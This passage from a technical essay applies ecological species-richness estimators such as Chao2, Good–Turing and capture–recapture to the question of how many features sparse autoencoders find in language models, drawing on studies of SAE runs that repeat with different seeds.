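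$$\hat S_{\text{Chao2}}=S_{\text{obs}}+\frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

The proof uses the same inequality. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that species $i$ is present in a given unit, the species is absent from all $T$ units with probability $(1-\pi_i)^T$, present in exactly one with probability $T\pi_i(1-\pi_i)^{T-1}$, and so on. The factor $(T-1)/T$ comes from these binomial probabilities and is close to 1 when there are many units.

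Chao2 suits features much better than Chao1 does. In Chao1, each observation is one animal of one species, and the species' shares add up to 1. A token of text activates many latents at once. If an observation is one latent being active on one token, the observations arrive in large, related batches, and the assumption that they are independent fails badly. In Chao2, the observation is a whole document. Each feature has its own chance of being present in a document, and these chances need not add up to 1.

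Repetition within a document is also a problem. A latent for a rare disease might be active on 40 tokens of one medical article and nowhere else. Counting documents makes it a singleton, which reflects how nearly the researchers missed it better than a count of 40 tokens does. Both estimators depend heavily on the number of singletons, so counting tokens would tend to underestimate the number of missing features.

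Chao2 doesn't require features to occur independently of one another, either. The expected values of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are sums over features, and a sum of expectations is the same whether or not the features tend to occur together. Only the documents have to be independent draws. But features that often occur together make $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ vary more from sample to sample, which makes the estimate more uncertain.

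Coverage needs a similar adjustment. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study models in which one observation can have any number of features, meaning attributes that are either present or absent. Their estimator is still $Q_1/T$, but it now estimates the expected number of new features in the next observation, which can be greater than 1.

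Suppose a researcher runs an SAE on 1,000 documents, and 5,000 latents are active in exactly one of them. The next document should then activate about 5,000 / 1,000 = 5 new latents, meaning latents that were not active in any of the first 1,000. If documents activate 200 latents on average, about 5 / 200 = 2.5% of the latents active in the next document will be new, so coverage is about 97.5%. Ayed and colleagues also prove that no estimator's worst-case error shrinks at a faster rate than this one's. For 1,000 documents with 200 latents each, their bound implies a typical error of at most about 0.7 new latents per document.

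### Two samples

With only two sampling units, Chao2 reduces to the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose they catch 100 fish, mark and release them, then later catch another 100 and find that 40 have marks. Marked fish make up 40% of the second catch, so the 100 marked fish are probably about 40% of the fish in the lake, which gives a total of about 250. In general, two catches of size $N$ with $m$ fish in common give an estimate of $N^2/m$. The two catches contain 160 different fish, 120 caught once and 40 caught twice, so Chao2 also gives $160+\tfrac12\cdot120^2/80=250$.

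This estimate also tends to be too low when some fish are easier to catch than others. The expected catch is $\sum\pi_i$ and the expected overlap is $\sum\pi_i^2$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, $(\sum\pi_i)^2\le S\sum\pi_i^2$, so $N^2/m$ is typically at most $S$.

The estimate can be far too low. If half of 1,000 species have a 90% chance of appearing in a sample and the other half have a 10% chance, each sample contains about 500 species and two samples share about 410, so the estimate is $500^2/410\approx610$. The two samples together already contain about 590 species, so the estimate implies that about 20 remain unseen, when the true number is about 410. The same could happen with latents from two SAE training runs, if training finds some features nearly every time and others only rarely.

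### Extrapolating the discovery curve

The same counts can also answer Corbet's question about a second trip. Let $t$ be the ratio of future effort to past effort. A species is new in the second period if it is absent from the first and present in the second, so the expected number of new species is

$$E[U]=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\left(1-e^{-t\lambda_i}\right)$$

Expanding the bracket as a power series gives $t\lambda_i-\tfrac{(t\lambda_i)^2}{2}+\tfrac{(t\lambda_i)^3}{6}-\dots$. When each term is multiplied by $e^{-\lambda_i}$ and added over species, the result is $t^k$ times the expected number of species that appear $k$ times. Good and his colleague Toulmin replaced these expected numbers with the observed ones in 1956:

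$$\hat U=t\,s_1-t^2s_2+t^3s_3-t^4s_4+\dots$$

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) applies the formula to the first fifteen of Corbet's counts. With $t=1$, the sum 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + ⋯ gives the 75 new species mentioned earlier.

The formula works well up to $t=1$, where it is nearly unbiased whatever the distribution of species. Beyond that, the powers of $t$ dominate the estimate. Corbet caught six species exactly 15 times each. Predicting four more years of trapping instead of two means setting $t=2$, and those six species alone then add $6\times2^{15}=196{,}608$ to the estimate.

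Cutting the series off early doesn't fix this, because the answer then depends on where the cut falls. Orlitsky and colleagues cut it at a random point and average over the possible cuts, so that the errors from stopping at odd and even terms largely cancel. They prove that this works for $t$ up to the order of $\log n$, and that no estimator can work for larger $t$ across every possible distribution of species. The same limit applies to presence–absence data. The natural logarithm is about 14 for a million and 21 for a billion, so a thousand times more data increases the largest usable $t$ by only about half. These numbers indicate only the scale, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant.

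The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it measures error relative to the number of future observations. For the main example with $t=2$, the bound allows a typical error of the order of 10% of 20,000 observations, or 2,000 species. At 99% coverage, at most about 200 of those observations should bring a new species, so the bound alone is too loose to be useful here. The estimators can do much better than their worst case.

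Another way to extrapolate is to let the curve level off at the Chao1 estimate. Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013), in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, give the formula for $m'$ further observations:

$$S(n+m')\approx S_{\text{obs}}+\frac{s_1^2}{2s_2}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{2s_2}{n\,s_1}\right)^{m'}\right]$$

In the main example, another 10,000 observations would add about 69 species, and reaching 95% of the estimated 625 would take about 17,300. Since 625 is a lower bound, finding 95% of the real total would probably take more.

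### The failure under a power law

If the discovery curve follows a power law, $S(n)=c\,n^b$ with $b$ between 0 and 1, it flattens as sampling continues but never levels off. Chao1 then gives a finite estimate that means very little.

The argument starts from the general form of the curve, $S(n)=\sum_i(1-e^{-np_i})$. Differentiating it once and then again gives

$$S'(n)=\sum_ip_ie^{-np_i}=\frac{E[s_1]}{n},\qquad S''(n)=-\sum_ip_i^2e^{-np_i}=-\frac{2E[s_2]}{n^2}$$

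The singletons therefore measure the slope of the curve, as in rarefaction, and the doubletons measure how fast it bends. For the power law, these become $E[s_1]=b\,S(n)$ and $E[s_2]=\tfrac12b(1-b)\,S(n)$. Substituting them into Chao1 gives

$$\hat S_{\text{Chao1}}=S(n)+\frac{b}{1-b}S(n)=\frac{S(n)}{1-b}$$

The estimate is a fixed multiple of the number already found. With $b=0.5$ it is always exactly double:

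| Observations | Species found | Singletons | Chao1 estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 250 | 1,000 | 97.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 99.75% |
| 100,000,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 99.975% |

At every stage, the collector would conclude that they had found half of the species. Meanwhile, coverage approaches 100%, even though the number of species found keeps growing tenfold with each hundredfold increase in effort.

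The main example's counts of 100 singletons and 40 doubletons are exactly what a power law with $b=0.2$ predicts when 500 species have been found. If that is the true curve, 100,000 observations would yield about 792 species, well above the estimate of 625.

Rarefaction offers a partial check. With half the sample, Chao1 should still give close to 625 if the missing species are all about equally rare. Under the power law, it would give about 544 and keep rising as the sample grew. If the estimate rises with sample size, that is a good reason not to report it as the total.

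*On the variance of the number of occupied boxes* notes that if a population has infinitely many kinds, the number found increases without limit as sampling continues. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) collects results on such populations, including those that follow power laws. A real network presumably has a finite number of features, but if its discovery curve follows a power law over the whole range that anyone has sampled, the counts are the same as they would be if the power law continued forever.

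### Why no upper bound comes without assumptions

Better estimators can't remove this problem, because different totals can produce the same data. If the lake holds 250 fish, each with a 40% chance of being caught on each occasion, the biologists will on average catch 100 each time, with 40 in common. They will get the same averages if it holds 400 fish, of which 150 have a 50% chance and 250 have a 10% chance, or 1,840 fish, of which 159 have a 50% chance and 1,681 have a chance of about 1.2%. The two catches determine the total if all fish are equally easy to catch, but they set only a minimum if the chances can vary without restriction.

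More sampling rules out some of these possibilities but always leaves others. In the main example, a million extra species, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, would add only about one singleton to the sample.

Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose a method gives an upper limit on the ratio of missing species to found ones, and the limit is correct at least 95% of the time whatever the species' frequencies are. Then the limit must be infinite at least 95% of the time. The result for the total number of species is slightly weaker, because the number found gives a little information about the total. If half the species have been found, the upper limit must be infinite at least about 60% of the time. Mao and Lindsay quote Good, who had long argued that usually only a lower bound is possible because there are likely to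 be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

Haegeman and colleagues showed the same thing with real data. They took a Brazilian soil sample with 2,880 kinds of bacteria among 26,079 individuals, and constructed communities of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 species whose rarefaction curves were all indistinguishable from the sample's. In each community, the rare species made up only 0.5% of all the bacteria.

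The estimates can also rank communities in the wrong order. In another constructed case, one community had a twentieth as many species as a second, but the Chao estimator put its count at almost ten times the other's. The community with fewer species had more species of moderate rarity, which are the ones a sample picks up. Ranking two networks by their estimated numbers of features would carry the same risk.

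An upper limit on the number of species requires an additional assumption. One option is to assume that every species makes up at least a share $1/k$ of the population, in which case there can't be more than $k$ species. Using this limit requires knowing $k$. Under the same assumption, Rajaraman and colleagues find that when the sample size $n$ is at least $k$, Chao1's worst-case mean squared error is smaller than that of counting the species found by a factor of at least $(n/k)^4$.

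Ecologists can also assume that species' abundances follow a particular family of distributions. Chiu compared three estimators that all assume a gamma distribution, using 1,000 observations from a simulated community of 1,000 species whose abundances didn't follow one. Their estimates averaged 954, 1,123 and 6,701. Haegeman and colleagues object that a sample can't show which family is right, because the families differ mainly in the rare species that the sample has missed.

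The number of species also cannot exceed the number of organisms, since each species needs at least one individual. Haegeman and colleagues use this limit to construct an upper estimate. If the forest in the main example held $10^{15}$ organisms, the upper estimate would be about $10^{13}$ species, compared with a lower estimate of 625. Even this limit has no obvious equivalent for text, because there is no fixed stock of documents corresponding to the organisms.

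Mao and Lindsay improve the lower bound by deriving a series of bounds that starts with Chao1 and then also uses the numbers of species seen three times, four times and so on. Each bound is at least as close to the truth as the one before, but harder to estimate precisely. In one of their examples, geneticists had found 1,825 genes from 2,586 sequence fragments. Chao1 gives about 5,900 genes, and the next bound gives 7,392. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) takes the same approach for the large samples from modern gene sequencing.

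### Hill numbers

Richness counts every species equally, however rare. Other measures of diversity give less weight to rare species, which makes them easier to estimate. Hill numbers form a family that includes both kinds:

$$D_q=\left(\sum_{i=1}^Sp_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Here $p_i$ is species $i$'s share of all individuals or, for features, feature $i$'s share of all occurrences. The order $q$ sets how much weight common species get. At $q=0$ every term is 1, and the result is the richness. At $q=2$ the result is $1/\sum p_i^2$. The formula has no value at $q=1$, but as $q$ approaches 1 it approaches $e^H$, where $H=-\sum p_i\ln p_i$ is the entropy. Bereska and colleagues compute $e^H$ as the effective number of features.

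Gotelli and Chao (2013), in *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Species Diversity, and Biotic Similarity*, describe the units of Hill numbers as equivalent numbers of equally abundant species. A forest with 50 equally common species has a Hill number of 50 at every order. The forest with 1,000 common species and a million very rare ones that together make up a thousandth of the catch has a Hill number of 1,015 at order 1, as before, and about 1,002 at order 2.

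Order 2 is easy to estimate because $\sum p_i^2$ is the chance that two random observations belong to the same species. A sample of reasonable size contains many pairs of observations, and the share of pairs that match is an unbiased estimate of this chance. The million rare species have almost no effect on the estimate, since two observations are very unlikely to come from the same rare species.

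At order 1 the rare species matter a little more. In that forest they add about 0.02 to the entropy. If there were ten million of them, sharing the same thousandth of the catch, they would add another 0.002. The Hill number would then rise by about 0.2%, while the richness would rise almost tenfold. A large error in the number of missing species therefore causes only a small error in the Hill number, provided their combined share of the catch is small. Coverage estimates that share.

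Haegeman and colleagues tested this on a simulated community of a million species whose abundances followed a power law. They computed a lower and an upper estimate of each Hill number from two extreme assumptions about the missing species. The lower estimate assumes that the missing species are about as common as the rarest species in the sample, and the upper estimate assumes that each has a single individual. For orders above 1, the two estimates almost coincided, even with a sample of 100 individuals. Below order 1 they diverged widely, and at order 0 the gap was still very large with a sample of a million individuals. The estimates followed the same pattern for nine real samples from soil and seawater.

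The authors recommend diversity of orders 1 and 2 over richness for comparing microbial communities, and the advice also applies to comparing networks. But neither number helps determine whether a rare feature is missing from the catalogue.

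## Counting features across more text and repeated training runs

Researchers can apply Chao2 to features by treating either documents or training runs as the sampling units. More documents can only reveal latents the SAE already has, while another training run can produce new ones.

### Reading more text with one dictionary

To draw the curve over text, a researcher runs a trained SAE on a random sample of documents and counts the documents in which each latent is active at least once. Suppose the SAE has 16,384 latents, and 15,000 of them are active somewhere in a sample of 10,000 documents, 300 in exactly one document and 150 in exactly two. Chao2 adds $300^2/(2\times150)=300$ latents, so at least 15,300 are probably alive. The other 1,084 are either dead or too rare to estimate from this sample.

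The dictionary size limits the number of live latents to 16,384 without any further assumptions, whereas ecologists have no such upper limit. A researcher can also hope to find all the live latents, since *Richness Estimation and Completeness*, a guide to the ecologists' methods, treats a sample with no singletons as a sign that almost nothing remains unseen.

A plateau shows only how many of the dictionary's own latents are alive, and the curve may need a lot of text to reach one. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the prevalence of latents tends towards a Zipf distribution, in which frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank, as it is for English words. The 10,000th most common latent would then be about ten times rarer than the 1,000th, and ten times as much text would reach about ten times further down the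 list. Such a curve bends sharply only when few of the dictionary's latents remain to be found, so the bend depends more on the dictionary's size than on the number of features the network represents.

Besides the clustering of activations discussed earlier, another reason to sample whole documents is that a survey of short snippets would wrongly list some latents as dead. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) tested the latents of an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 on the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. A minority responded to none of them, and these tended to have the more interesting meanings.

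Even with whole documents, the rarest latents are the hardest to classify. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes one dictionary of 32,768 latents for four language models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The researchers classified each latent by which models used it on more than 0.1% of tokens, first on 20,000 tokens and then on 100,000. Of the latents that all four models used in the smaller sample, 92% stayed in that class in the larger one. Of those that only one model seemed to use, 22% stayed in that class, 36% passed the cut-off in more than one model, and 42% fell below it in every model. In the larger sample, 19,190 latents were below the cut-off in every model.

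At 20,000 tokens, the 0.1% cut-off is 20 activations, which could all come from one article. Those 19,190 latents aren't necessarily dead, since a latent active on 50 of the 100,000 tokens would be among them. Templeton and colleagues used a much stricter test, counting a latent as dead only if it didn't activate on any of ten million tokens. But a latent that is active on one token in ten million would still be counted as dead about 37% of the time if its activations were independent.

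### Training on more text

Training an SAE on more text can change which latents it has. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens with otherwise identical settings, and compared each of the smaller runs with the 500-million-token run. They used three language models and four kinds of SAE.

For Gemma 2 2B, they reported two of these kinds in detail. The ReLU type has the sparsity penalty described earlier. Instead of a penalty, BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in each batch of tokens, so the average number of active latents per token is fixed. They matched latents with the one-to-one rule of Paulo and Belrose.

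| Training tokens | BatchTopK: encoder and decoder agree on the partner | BatchTopK: cosines also reach 0.7 | ReLU: cosines also reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Agreement on a latent's partner is weak evidence that the two latents are the same feature. In one example, the agreed partner of a latent for the word "average" is a latent for mathematical formatting.

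Reconstruction came close to the 500-million-token level much sooner than the latents did. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) also found an early plateau in reconstruction. It separates the number of distinct activation vectors an SAE sees from the total number it sees, counting repeats. With the total fixed at 128 million, explained variance stopped improving at 8 to 16 million distinct vectors for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, and at 16 to 32 million for one twice as large. An SAE trained on that many distinct vectors would reconstruct about as well as it ever will, but which latents it learns could still change.

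The comparison by Ghosh and colleagues probably overstates how reproducible the latents are. In two of the three example pairs they print, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same initial weights. If they did, SAEs that started from different weights would probably match less well.

### Nine runs of one SAE

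Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same eight billion tokens, in the same order, from one layer of Pythia 160M. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger open model from Meta, the figure was 30%.

These percentages are enough to apply the two-catch method for fish. Paulo and Belrose don't do this themselves, so the estimates below are arithmetic on their published figures. Each run is a catch of 32,768 latents, and 42% of the second catch already has a mark. The estimated total is

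$$\frac{N^2}{m}=\frac{32{,}768^2}{0.42\times32{,}768}=\frac{32{,}768}{0.42}\approx78{,}000$$

They then trained seven more SAEs, which showed that the estimate of 78,000 is much too low. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight, which gives $9\times0.35\times32{,}768\approx103{,}200$ singletons. The other 65% of the latents in any one run, about 21,300, are distinct from one another and from all the singletons. The nine runs therefore contain at least 124,500 distinct latents, about 60% more than that estimate.

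The two-catch method assumes that every feature is equally likely to turn up in a run. If so, each feature would have a 0.42 chance, and a latent from one run would be missing from the other eight with probability $0.58^8$, or about 1%. The observed share was 35%, so some latents must turn up in nearly every run and others in very few. The method underestimates the total when features vary in this way.

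The nine runs also give the slope of the discovery curve. Leaving out one run would remove the kinds found only in that run, so the ninth run added about 11,500 new kinds. By the Good–Turing rule, a tenth run would add about as many. Sample coverage is about 65%, so about 65% of the latents in a tenth run should match one from an earlier run.

Chao2 can use all nine runs. Let $a_1$ be the number of latents in a typical run that appear in no other run, and $a_2$ the number that appear in exactly one other. With $T$ runs, there are $Q_1=Ta_1$ kinds that appear once and $Q_2=Ta_2/2$ that appear twice, since each of those appears in two runs. Chao2's estimate of the missing kinds then simplifies to

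$$\frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}=(T-1)\,\frac{a_1^2}{a_2}$$

Paulo and Belrose give $a_1$ but not $a_2$. The Chao2 estimate is at least about 246,000 whatever $a_2$ is, because a small $a_2$ makes the missing term large, and a large $a_2$ means that the runs have already found more distinct kinds. This is more than three times the two-run estimate, and Chao2 itself only estimates a lower bound.

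Paulo and Belrose plotted the share of latents found in only one run against the number of runs. The share fell slowly, and a power law with a constant added fitted it much better than a power law alone. If that fit holds for any number of runs, a fixed share of the latents in every new dictionary will be new, and the discovery curve will keep climbing in a straight line. A network presumably can't have infinitely many features, so either the share will eventually fall below that constant or many of the unmatched latents aren't separate features.

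The most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine runs and the least active in only one. However, a significant number of unmatched latents were active more often than latents that every run shared, so how often a latent is active in text doesn't determine its chance of appearing in a run. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that activation frequency alone was a poor predictor of whether a latent would reappear in other runs.

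A synthetic test in *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritize consistent features, shows how misleading agreement between runs can be. The researchers planted 400,000 features in 50,000 groups of unequal frequency and trained three SAEs at each of four sizes, the largest with 10,000 latents. As the dictionaries grew, the runs began to agree on moderately frequent features as well as the most frequent ones. Two of the largest dictionaries would give the right total only if they shared just 250 latents, or 2.5%. If they shared half, the estimate would be 20,000, a twentieth of the true number.

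### Ninety-six runs

Nine runs are enough to show that some latents reappear more often than others, but they give only a rough estimate of each latent's rate. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens per run. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active latents on each token, with $k = 64$. The researchers chose one run as the anchor and calculated a reappearance rate for each of its latents, defined as the share of the other 95 runs that contained a match with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

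The rates averaged about 0.75, and their distribution had two peaks. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The researchers called a latent stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. One of their tables lists 52.2% of latents as stable and 9.8% as unstable, while another, apparently for the same settings, lists 44.7% and 8.0%.

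These figures again lead to an underestimate. Treating two runs as two catches gives $16{,}384/0.75\approx21{,}800$ features. But an unstable latent has a match in at most four of the 95 other runs, so each distinct unstable kind accounts for at most about five latents across the 96 runs. Even if only 8.0% of latents are unstable, there must be at least 25,000 distinct unstable kinds, which exceeds the estimated total without counting any stable latents.

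Gerasimov and colleagues next tested how much the unstable latents matter. They switched off a random set of stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because the unstable latents were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Switching off the unstable latents changed the explained variance only slightly, while switching off the stable ones reduced it substantially. GPT-2's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when the researchers put the altered reconstruction back into the model.

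A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and the explanations of unstable latents also tended to be shallower. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. Typical unstable latents responded to words starting with "Tor" or "wr". Stable ones more often responded to constructions like "so as to" or to groups of related words, such as words for storage containers. GPT-5 sorted latents into the two classes with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

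The researchers also merged several runs into one pool of distinct latents, much as Bussmann and Leask merged dictionaries of different sizes. The size of this pool, plotted against the number of runs, is effectively a discovery curve, although they wanted to build a better SAE. They filled a new 16,384-latent dictionary with the latents that reappeared most often in the pool and trained it briefly, on about two million tokens. Its explained variance was almost the same as that of an ordinary SAE. A dictionary of the latents that reappeared least often did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

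Much of the pool's growth therefore comes from latents that contribute little to reconstruction. But in the dictionary of frequently reappearing latents, the brief training moved some latents towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

### Why the least stable latents dominate the total

A reappearance rate gives a direct way to estimate how many similar kinds a run has missed. If 100 kinds each have a 5% chance of appearing in any run, one run will contain about five of them. Each of those five stands for 20 kinds, counting itself. In general, a latent with reappearance rate $p$ stands for $1/p$ kinds, and the estimated total is the sum over one run's latents:

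$$\hat S=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{run}}\frac{1}{p_i}$$

The sum is correct on average because a kind with rate $p_i$ adds $1/p_i$ to it in a fraction $p_i$ of runs, and so adds one on average.

The two-catch estimate is $N/\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average rate. The sum above is $N$ times the average of $1/p$. It is always at least as large as the two-catch estimate and can be far larger. For example, if half of the latents have a rate of 1 and half have a rate of 0.01, the average rate is about 0.5, so the two-catch estimate is about $2N$, while the sum is $50.5N$.

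The table uses the published GPT-2 shares of 52.2% stable and 9.8% unstable latents, which leaves 38% in between. The in-between latents must have an average rate of about 0.62 if the overall average is 0.75.

| Group | Latents in one run | Assumed rate | Kinds they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8,552 | 0.98 | 8,700 |
| In between | 6,226 | 0.62 | 10,000 |
| Unstable | 1,606 | 0.05 | 32,100 |
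| Unstable | 1,606 | 0.01 | 160,600 |
| Unstable | 1,606 | 0.001 | 1,606,000 |

The three rows for unstable latents are alternatives, giving a total of about 51,000 with a rate of 0.05, 179,000 with 0.01 and 1.6 million with 0.001. At any of these rates, fewer than a tenth of the latents account for most of the total. The 10,000 for the middle group is a minimum, because any spread in that group's rates raises the average of $1/p$.

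Even 95 comparisons aren't enough to tell low rates apart. A latent with a rate of 0.01 has about a 38% chance of having no match in 95 runs, and a latent with a rate of 0.001 has about a 91% chance. Both would then have an observed rate of zero, so $1/p$ would be undefined. Counting the latent's own run raises the smallest possible rate to 1/96, but the sum then counts only the kinds that the 96 runs have already found. Estimating what they missed still requires an assumption about rates too low to measure, as Mao and Lindsay's theorem implies.

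### Missing features or different directions for the same ones

The $1/p$ argument assumes that each unstable latent is a real feature that most runs miss. Gerasimov and colleagues favour another explanation, that several features may lie in a low-dimensional part of the activation space where many different sets of directions reconstruct the activations about equally well. Each run then learns a different set, so a latent fails to reappear even though every run covers the same region.

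Several of their results support this. The directions of the unstable latents spread over about 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Unstable latents also occupied much the same region from run to run, and a classifier trained to recognise them in one run worked almost as well on others.

Still, the shared region spans about 450 of the 768 dimensions, or 59% of the space. The finding rules out the idea that unstable latents point in random directions, but it doesn't show that they are all versions of a few features.

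Their synthetic model shows that the explanation could work in principle. As described earlier, separate runs gave inconsistent results for the 20 features that lay in a single plane, but the researchers partly recovered these features. They took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added that latent's direction to the reconstruction error, and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the original latents were. The activations therefore still contained information about the 20 features, although the latents didn't separate them. But the clustering requires the number of features to be set in advance, and a discovery curve is supposed to estimate that number.

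A plane also shows how wrong a count can be in such a region. At a threshold of 0.7, two directions are distinct if they are more than about 45.6 degrees apart. Suppose every run places some latents exactly in the plane, and a researcher keeps adding runs and dropping any latent that matches one already listed. The list will end up with between four and seven directions, because no more than seven fit and fewer than four leave a gap big enough for another. The curve then levels off, even though the plane contains 20 features. A region with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more distinct directions, so the curve could climb for a long time while the number of features stayed the same.

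Continuous features could have a similar effect. Michaud and colleagues model an SAE that allocates its latents among features to minimize the total loss. A feature that is either present or absent needs one latent, but a feature that varies continuously, such as an angle, can keep using more latents, each covering a smaller part of its range. In one simulation, the most common feature was continuous and the rest were either present or absent. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to the continuous one. Separate runs might well divide that feature's range in different places, producing large numbers of unmatched latents.

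Some unmatched latents also appear to be features that other runs missed. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain latents and scored how well each explanation predicted when its latent would be active. Latents that appeared in more runs had better scores on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored highly. They concluded that any one training run probably misses some interpretable features.

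A control experiment weakens this argument. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The SAE latents could still get good explanation scores, so a good score isn't enough to show that a latent corresponds to something the network learned. Stability did distinguish the two networks, since the random copy had very few stable latents. This is also a problem for Chao-type estimates, because if most latents are singletons, the formulas will give a very large number of missing features, even for an untrained network.

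The masking tests don't settle the question either, because a real but rare feature would have little effect on the average loss. The researchers compensated for how often unstable latents were active, but not for how much a latent might matter on the few tokens where it is active. For example, a latent for a dangerous chemical could be important to a safety auditor even if it had almost no effect on average loss.

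A more direct test would use only the tokens on which an unmatched latent is active. If other runs reconstruct those tokens noticeably worse than the run with the latent, they probably lack some information that the latent captures. If they reconstruct the tokens equally well, they probably represent the same information with other latents.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* includes a related test of latents that do have a match. On the evaluation text, the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while the next most similar latent in the other run had a correlation of at most 0.03. The paper presents this as evidence against the shared-region account, and it is good evidence that a match at 0.7 usually identifies the same feature rather than a nearby direction in a shared region. It provides little evidence about latents with no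 match, which are the ones that inflate the total.

### How sparsity and training length change the count

Estimates of the number of features in a layer of GPT-2 depend on how the SAE is trained, although the actual number shouldn't. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE on layer 7, all with 16,384 latents. The last column of the table gives the result of applying the $1/p$ rule to their figures, assuming that unstable latents have a rate of 0.01.

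| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable | Kinds the unstable latents stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 4,900 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 55,700 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86,800 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 160,600 |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 193,300 |

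JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent. At about 60 active latents per token, the value in the last column is more than thirty times higher for the TopK SAE than for the ReLU SAE. The ReLU SAE also reconstructs less accurately, so it may leave out whatever the unstable latents in the TopK SAE represent. Alternatively, the sparsity penalty may make every run learn the same directions when others would work equally well. The stability figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

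Training each SAE for longer can lower the estimated total number of features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* studied TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M with 8,192 latents and three seeds. Excluding latents that matched in only one of the other two runs, the share of stable latents rose from 15% after 50 million training tokens to 76% after a billion. The formulas infer fewer missing features when reappearance rates are higher, so a total estimated from briefly trained SAEs will partly reflect incomplete training.

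More training may not remove the problem entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell and then settled at about 8%, although the stable share was still rising slowly. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same latents, provided that training finds the best solution and all the best solutions use the same directions. A lasting unstable share suggests that at least one of these conditions fails.

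In the Pythia 70M SAEs, stability after a billion tokens fell abruptly from about 56% of latents at 128 active latents per token to only 3.4% at 256. This was partly because 69.3% of the latents at 256 were dead, but even among those active often enough to measure, only about 16% were stable. Anyone applying an estimator should remove dead latents first. They usually match nothing, so they would add about 5,700 false singletons per run.

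All three seed studies also used the same training data order for every run and varied only the initial weights. The runs were therefore probably more alike than fully independent ones would be, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimated total. Published collections of SAEs can be even less independent. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed.

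### Estimates that researchers could make now

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a Chao-type or capture–recapture estimate for SAE latents. Searches of arXiv and the wider web found only applications to related problems. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) draws on the unseen-species literature to estimate how many theorems language models know. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation to situations that a deployed machine learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably.

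*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) comes closest in method. It groups a model's outputs into clusters, treats the clusters as species, and plots the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next output will belong to a new cluster. One version groups outputs by the words they share, which puts paraphrases in separate clusters and inflates the number of singletons, so the curves are upper limits on novelty. A strict rule for matching latents also inflates the number of singletons.

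The reappearance counts from the 96 GPT-2 runs already allow a direct estimate. They give $a_1$, the number of anchor latents with no match in any other run, and $a_2$, the number with a match in exactly one. The Chao2 estimate of the number of missing kinds is then $95\,a_1^2/a_2$. For example, if 200 latents had no match and 100 had one, Chao2 would add 38,000 kinds to those already in the pool. Repeating the calculation with 12, 24 and 48 of the runs would show whether the estimate settles or keeps rising, and repeating it at matching thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 would show how much it depends on the matching rule.

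## Counting features across dictionary sizes

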